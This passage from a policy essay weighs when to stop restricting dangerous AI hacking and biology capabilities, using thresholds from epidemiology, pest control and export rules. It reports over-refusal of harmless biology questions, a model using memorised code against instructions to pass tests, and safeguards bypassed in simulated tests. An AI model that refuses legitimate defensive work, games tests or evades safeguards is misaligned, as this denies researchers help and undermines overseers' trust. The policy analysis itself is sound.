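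A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it or that it finds by searching the web, though the user could usually have read the source too. In the experiments, no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a lot of text, and that further retraining would need only cheap computing. The protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to collect suitable text. Building the harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

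The models in the experiments were also much weaker than the best open-weight ones. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned, and these experiments cannot show whether it would.

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small share of the training text. It has worked poorly for toxic language, which a model can produce without knowing any particular fact. Hacking is also a poor candidate for filtering, because Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skill at coding and reasoning. A developer that filtered out all the text behind that skill would lose much of what makes the model useful.

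A developer has to filter the data before training, so this method can't help with GLM-5.2 or any other model that is already public. It could still prevent the next open-weight model from adding to the danger. Several companies had said by 2025 that they filtered harmful material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

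### Whether delay is worth more in biology

One argument for continuing to restrict information is that defences against disease take so long to build. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year, and getting every DNA supplier to screen could take several. If a defence needs T months and a restriction holds the capability back for t months, people are exposed for

T − t months, or not at all if t is at least T

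Delay stays valuable for much longer in biology than in software, provided that somebody is building the defence. If developers can fix a software flaw in three months, a four-month restriction covers the whole period, and the fourth month adds nothing. If a biological defence takes 36 months, the same restriction leaves people exposed for 32 months, but each extra month of delay removes a month of exposure until the defence is ready. A single month could matter a great deal if an attack could start a pandemic.

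The opposing argument is that information control has already failed, so governments should focus on screening, materials and detection. SecureBio's refusal results are good evidence that control has failed. The calculation also supports this, since a lag of around four months is a small part of the time these defences need. SecureBio itself still wants to restrict the most dangerous information, and its researchers hope that developers will adopt a common minimum standard. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI likewise told reporters that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". But according to The Next Web, the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models does not cover open-weight ones.

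The claim that control has failed is convincing for the help that current open-weight models give, but not for every capability. Helping an expert develop a new type of weapon is a different ability from guiding a novice through a known procedure. Anthropic did not think Opus 4.8 crossed its threshold for helping experts in this way, so that capability could probably still be contained in mid-2026, although the company has released stronger models since.

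Governments also don't usually have to choose between the two approaches, because AI developers pay for filtering and safeguards while public health agencies pay for most disease surveillance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the openness of each release on demonstrated safety, while investing in both technical safeguards and society's preparedness.

The approaches do conflict when safeguards obstruct the people building defences. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, a researcher asked several models about a method of preparing patients' samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them, which is part of disease detection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all the other models answered, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro at a cost of five cents. A specialist colleague scored the best answers from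 Kimi K3 and V4-Pro at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%.

This was a single question, and SecureBio found that most models answered nearly all of its 144 harmless prompts. The lowest-scoring model answered 75%. The models mostly made mistaken refusals on questions close to dangerous subjects, which people working on outbreaks and vaccines are likely to ask.

Marshall and colleagues suggest dividing sensitive biology into two levels. Models would refuse the most dangerous information to all general users, but would discuss other dual-use research with scientists whose identity the developer had verified. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for closed models trained on filtered data, in which only trusted users could connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge. Neither arrangement would work for a model that people run on their own computers.

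## Which threshold rules carry over to AI capabilities

Epidemiologists can estimate how many people each patient infects, and pest surveyors can map an infestation. Officials deciding whether to keep restricting an AI capability also need something to measure. The table pairs each rule from the older fields with the closest quantity in AI.

| Rule | What it measures | Who applies it | Nearest AI quantity | Can anyone measure it today? |
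|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 × θ below 1 | Infections each case causes before isolation can start | Epidemiologists advising health authorities | New copies each copy leads to before anyone can act | No, because private copies leave no trace |
| Infested area | How much land managers would have to clear | Pest committees | Number of copies, or of developers with the capability | Copies no, developers roughly |
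| A remaining scarce input | Whether governments still control something the weapon needs | Nuclear inspectors and suppliers | Unfixed software flaws, or DNA and laboratory materials | Partly |
| Lower and upper bounds | The gap between what is already widespread and what a dangerous use needs | Export officials and outside researchers | The best open-weight model, and the weakest model that can do a given harm | Lower bound yes, upper bound poorly |
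| Foreign availability | Whether a target country can get enough of a comparable foreign product | US Commerce Department, with a presidential override | A foreign open-weight model's results on the restricted task | Yes, if people agree on what "comparable" means |

### What the rules would measure

R0 × θ is the hardest rule to use. If one public upload of a model led to 1,000 downloads, the authority could keep R0 × θ below 1 only by removing the file before anyone had downloaded it. The rule also leaves out developers who develop the capability without copying it. Z.ai, for example, says GLM-5.3 got its hacking ability from Z.ai's own training.

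Infested area carries over a little better. In California's weed programmes, the odds of success fell in steps as infestations grew, but the odds of containing an AI model drop to zero at its first public release. Before that, the number of developers with the capability is a reasonable substitute for area. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expects a joint pause in development to work only while few actors have a dangerous capability. By late July 2026, models from at least three companies in two countries had completed AISI's 32-step network attack, so a pause would already have been difficult to arrange.

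Controls on a scarce input have a long history outside nuclear policy. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, not information about toxicity. For AI, computing power is a poor input to control because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. For hacking, unfixed flaws are a better input to control, because most exploits need one and defenders can reduce the supply.

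The two bounds from the supercomputer study carry over most directly. The lower bound becomes the ability of the best open-weight model, which CAISI and AISI already measure. To find the upper bound, testers would look for the weakest model that can cause a particular kind of harm, for example by repeating the Firefox experiment with weaker and weaker models. They would have to repeat the search regularly, because better software around a weaker model can let it cause the same harm.

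A foreign model that anyone can download meets three of the four foreign availability criteria almost automatically. It comes from a non-US source, the target country can get it, and it can be copied without limit. The decision then depends on whether the model's quality is comparable.

Test scores are an imperfect guide to quality. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly output code from memory after being told not to, and used it to reach correct answers. Cutting off its internet access would not have helped, because it had learned the code in training. Irregular had found closed models using memorised code too, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect which model had more of the test material in its training data. Flaws that became public after a model's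 release, like those in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, are a fairer test.

### What the rules imply for July and October 2026

The table applies the three most usable rules to hacking and biology.

| Rule | Hacking, July | Hacking, October | Biology, July | Biology, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability | Keep restricting Mythos Preview | Stop restricting Mythos Preview, keep restricting Mythos 5 | Accept that help at GLM-5.2's level is public | The same, and test newer open-weight models |
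| Two bounds | Protect full browser exploits | Give up on Firefox exploits, protect Chrome exploits | Protect help for experts with new weapons | The same, unless an open-weight model already gives it |
| Scarce input | Fix flaws before open-weight models catch up | Get fixes to users faster | Screen DNA orders and control materials | The same |

In July the best open-weight model in CAISI's tests scored less than 40% of Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench. That was not comparable quality, so the restriction still had a purpose. By October GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours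 and 130 in six, still fewer than the 181 that Mythos 5 completed in two.

The two bounds give a more detailed answer because they distinguish between kinds of harm. GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox but apparently not Chrome, so a sensible threshold in October would have covered models that could break into a current version of Chrome.

In biology, refusals by other models no longer kept much of what GLM-5.2 could explain out of reach, but it was probably still worth having them refuse to help experts with new weapons. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 covered hacking, so officials would have needed separate biology tests in October before assuming that nothing had changed. DNA screening was worthwhile in both months, whatever the tests found.

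None of these rules gives officials advance warning that a restriction will end. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and GLM-5.3's weights were public less than eight weeks later. An official who looked only at the current best open-weight model would have been right to keep the restriction in July, but would have had no reason to prepare for its end. Officials also need an estimate of the open-weight lag. In July, AISI's range of four to seven months, counted from Mythos Preview's launch, implied that open-weight models would catch up between August and November.

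### A fixed capability gets cheaper

AI is also harder to contain than most of the older hazards because copying a model costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. A mite has to travel to the next hive, and each new nuclear state has to produce its own nuclear material or persuade somebody to supply it. Perfect security at one AI company would prevent theft but would not stop a rival from reaching the same capability independently.

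Even a capability that stays the same becomes easier to afford. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. A task that costs $10,000 now would then cost, after t years,

$10,000 / 13ᵗ

That is about $770 after one year and $59 after two. The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and the rate for hacking may differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of AI prices, mentions earlier estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two mathematics tests. The table shows how much the results depend on which estimate is used.

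| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (lower earlier estimate) | $3,100 | $960 |
| 7-fold (games, low end) | $1,400 | $200 |
| 13-fold (all five benchmarks) | $770 | $59 |
| 19-fold (mathematics, high end) | $530 | $28 |
| 24.5-fold (higher earlier estimate) | $410 | $17 |

Even at the slowest rate, the task costs less than a tenth as much after two years.

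The cost also falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly achieved score initially drops at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate slowed smoothly, the $10,000 task would cost roughly $270 after one year and $28 after two. Much of the saving would come while the capability was still new, when defenders with early access could also benefit.

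An attack also takes human labor, however. Kumari reports that Anthropic's $20.40 Chrome exploit also took 20 minutes of human attention, which would add $20 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. A 13-fold fall in the model's cost would reduce it to $1.57, but the total would fall only from about $40 to $22, unless a better model also needed less supervision.

Still, officials can't rely for long on an attack being expensive. The US export threshold for supercomputers had to rise a little more than twofold a year between 1993 and 2002, and officials struggled to keep it up to date. With the cost of a task falling 13-fold a year, a rule based on that cost would be badly out of date within months.

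### How efficiency spreads a capability

Pilz and colleagues explain why a dangerous capability appears first in a few places and then spreads. A developer's money buys computing operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware. The operations then produce a model with some level of performance, which depends on the training method:

performance = f_method(f_hardware(spending))

Both steps improve over time, so more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements let the richest developers reach a higher level for the money they already spend, which is the performance effect. A leading company can stay ahead while everyone else gains the capabilities it had a year or two earlier.

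Their figures for image recognition fit together well. Operations per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the operations needed about every nine months. Multiplying the two yearly improvements gives

1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6

so training should become 3.6 times cheaper each year. The actual cost of training one kind of image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year.

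These are the costs of training a model from scratch, which matter to a company that wants its own. Z.ai paid to train GLM-5.3, but everyone who downloaded the weights avoided that cost. Pilz and colleagues' theory describes a capability spreading gradually as it gets cheaper, but a public release spreads it at once.

Rules based on the size of a training run are also undermined as training needs less computation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the number of operations language models need for the same performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold in the US Diffusion Rule, would take about 3.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.4 × 10²⁵ after two years, far below the threshold. Kembery notes that supporters of such thresholds want to adjust them over time, but that it is unclear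 what evidence or procedure officials would use.

Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models for defence, by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In October 2026 the best closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.3, so developers could do this for hacking. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where a better model may not find a cure for something that a slightly weaker one helped design. They want governments to prepare restrictions early for capabilities that favour the attacker this strongly.

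### Nonproliferation or an adaptation buffer

Some people draw a stronger conclusion and want to keep dangerous models out of reach indefinitely. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* summarises the case made by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that AI could soon make devastating attacks much easier, that enough people want to carry them out, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into models.

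Toner accepts most of the argument about the danger but rejects indefinite nonproliferation as the remedy. She distinguishes the frontier, which is whatever the best current model can do, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government can watch the few companies at the frontier, but to contain a fixed capability it has to watch more and more people as the cost of achieving it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

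She would use the adaptation buffer to prepare, for example by helping infrastructure companies improve their security, planning for recovery from large attacks, and stockpiling protective equipment. Targeted restrictions can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting people start earlier. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices work with known pathogens had already begun, because developers could see that capability coming.

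GLM-5.3 is a reasonable test of the nonproliferation plan. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so officials who watched only for large new training runs could have missed the improvement. Better security at Anthropic would not have stopped a rival from training its own model. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's closed Claude models with their safeguards on. A supporter of nonproliferation could fairly answer that nobody had tried monitoring, security and safeguards together, with China taking part.

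The adaptation buffer has a mixed record too. Glasswing's partners used the months before GLM-5.3 well, but open-source maintainers could not keep up.

Toner concedes that her approach may fail. The buffer may be too short or the adaptations too difficult, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Her argument is about people misusing AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. She supports some of the same measures for frontier targets, such as limiting chip exports so that fewer countries can build the largest computing clusters.

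The disagreement may be smaller in practice. When Toner presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which she also favours. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, seem to mean indefinite control.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. One of its examples is an email scam that steals a company's secrets. For avoidance, the company can make employees' contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise the scam and limit who has access to sensitive files. For remedy, it can plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful.

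The PHP flaws of October 2026 show why defence may not be enough. Sites that could not install the emergency updates in time needed a remedy, such as clean backups and a plan for going offline. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation can be slow even when people understand a danger. Measures against smoking, for example, took decades to introduce after its harms were widely known.

People also disagree about whether open-weight models help defenders enough to outweigh the danger. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

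Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Toner's approach still fits hacking better than biology, where defences take so long to build that targeted restrictions would have to last for years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's case is stronger for biology, though it depends on governments controlling something that stays scarce.

### Triggers set in advance

Writing down a trigger beforehand makes it harder for officials to drift, but the choice of trigger matters. Spending limits did not stop Australia's varroa managers from extending their programme three times in its last nine months, and Z.ai's only trigger for releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a date.

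A better trigger would be a test result. For example, officials could have decided in April 2026 to reconsider the restriction on Mythos Preview once an open-weight model reached 80% of Mythos Preview's success rate on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview succeeded in 13.7% of attempts, so the threshold would have been about 11%. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2%, which would have triggered the review.

With 410 attempts, GLM-5.3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 15%, and the range is probably wider because the attempts seem to be repeated tries at the same 41 flaws. Officials would have to decide beforehand what to do in doubtful cases. Under the break-even rule, they would probably favour whichever mistake does less harm. If the restriction inconveniences few people and lifting it would be hard to reverse, they should ask for strong evidence before ending it.

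Deciding case by case lets officials use facts nobody expected. In March 2020, New Zealand could not have written a good trigger for ending its COVID-19 elimination strategy, because nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or how the virus would change. As a compromise, the trigger could require a public decision without determining the outcome. Officials who wanted to continue would have to explain why, and people outside the programme would assess whether it was working, as Anderson suggested after the varroa response.

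Preparation needs its own, earlier trigger. Officials could start funding repairs when a closed model first shows a dangerous capability, and review the restriction when an open-weight model comes close. For Mythos Preview, those two dates were less than five months apart. Australia approved its plan for living with varroa almost five months after giving up on eradication. A similar delay for AI could use up all the time between the two dates.

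### Who should declare that containment is over

AI companies currently decide whether a rival's release justifies weakening their own safeguards, and they profit from deciding that it does. US supercomputer exporters had a similar interest in relaxing controls, but Commerce made the decision and GAO could criticise it. For AI, CAISI and AISI could supply the measurements and a separate government body could decide. Australia divides the work this way, with a technical committee that assesses feasibility and a National Management Group that votes, although industry has members on both.

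Industry should probably have a say in how the transition works, since maintainers and software companies will do most of it. But requiring everyone to agree is risky, because the need for agreement among 26 parties delayed Australia's varroa plan.

The decision also has to be quick. If an exporter had filed a foreign availability claim when GLM-5.3's weights came out, Commerce's four-month deadline would have fallen at the end of December. A presidential override could then have kept the control in place for up to 18 more months. If the cost of the same task fell 13-fold a year, it would fall about 47-fold in those 18 months. By contrast, the WHO took only days after laboratories identified the 2009 influenza virus to say that containing it was not feasible.

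One government's declaration would not bind the others. If the United States decided that a capability was still containable, a Chinese developer could publish it the next day, so the deciding body would at least need to know what developers abroad were about to release.

### When a declaration speeds the spread

Officially accepting that an AI capability has spread can encourage further spread, as with India's nuclear waiver. Companies may take the announcement as permission to drop safeguards, and attackers may learn from it which model to download.

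Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups want a hacking capability, and 200 of them have the skill and computers to run the open-weight model that has it. The other 800 rely on closed models, whose safeguards stop 90% of them. The number of groups with the capability is then

200 + 0.1 × 800 = 280

If closed developers respond to the announcement by dropping their safeguards, the number rises to 1,000. The capability had already escaped in the sense that nobody could recall it, but most of the groups still could not use it. As open-weight models become cheaper and easier to run, the number will grow from 200 even with the safeguards in place, and the safeguards will stop fewer groups.

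A declaration should therefore not lift restrictions automatically. Officials can state that a capability is public, start the transition, and separately decide which safeguards are still worth keeping. The allies treat North Korea roughly this way, preparing for a nuclear-armed state without rewarding it with recognition. Officials should also name the capability narrowly. "Exploits for Firefox from published fixes" would have been accurate in October, but "AI hacking" would have given companies an excuse to release much stronger models.

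Secrecy would avoid some of these problems but would leave defenders unprepared. In October, website owners needed to know to update at once or go offline. A warning can usually tell defenders what to do without explaining how an attack works, although attacks on encryption are an exception.

### Planning the transition

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. For hacking, a government could turn this into a funded plan while the capability is still in closed models. The plan would name the software to repair first, who will repair it and which organisation will pay them.

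In 2026, open-source maintainers would have needed to patch flaws up to seven times faster just to keep up with Anthropic's reports, so paying for more searching would not have been enough. Funding maintainers would probably have made better use of the buffer than another model for finding flaws.

The plan for biology would put more money into DNA screening, disease detection and vaccines, and keep restricting help that open-weight models cannot yet give.

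Both plans also need testing after the transition begins, as Australia's resistant mites showed. A software patch schedule that was fast enough for GLM-5.3 may be too slow for the next open-weight model.
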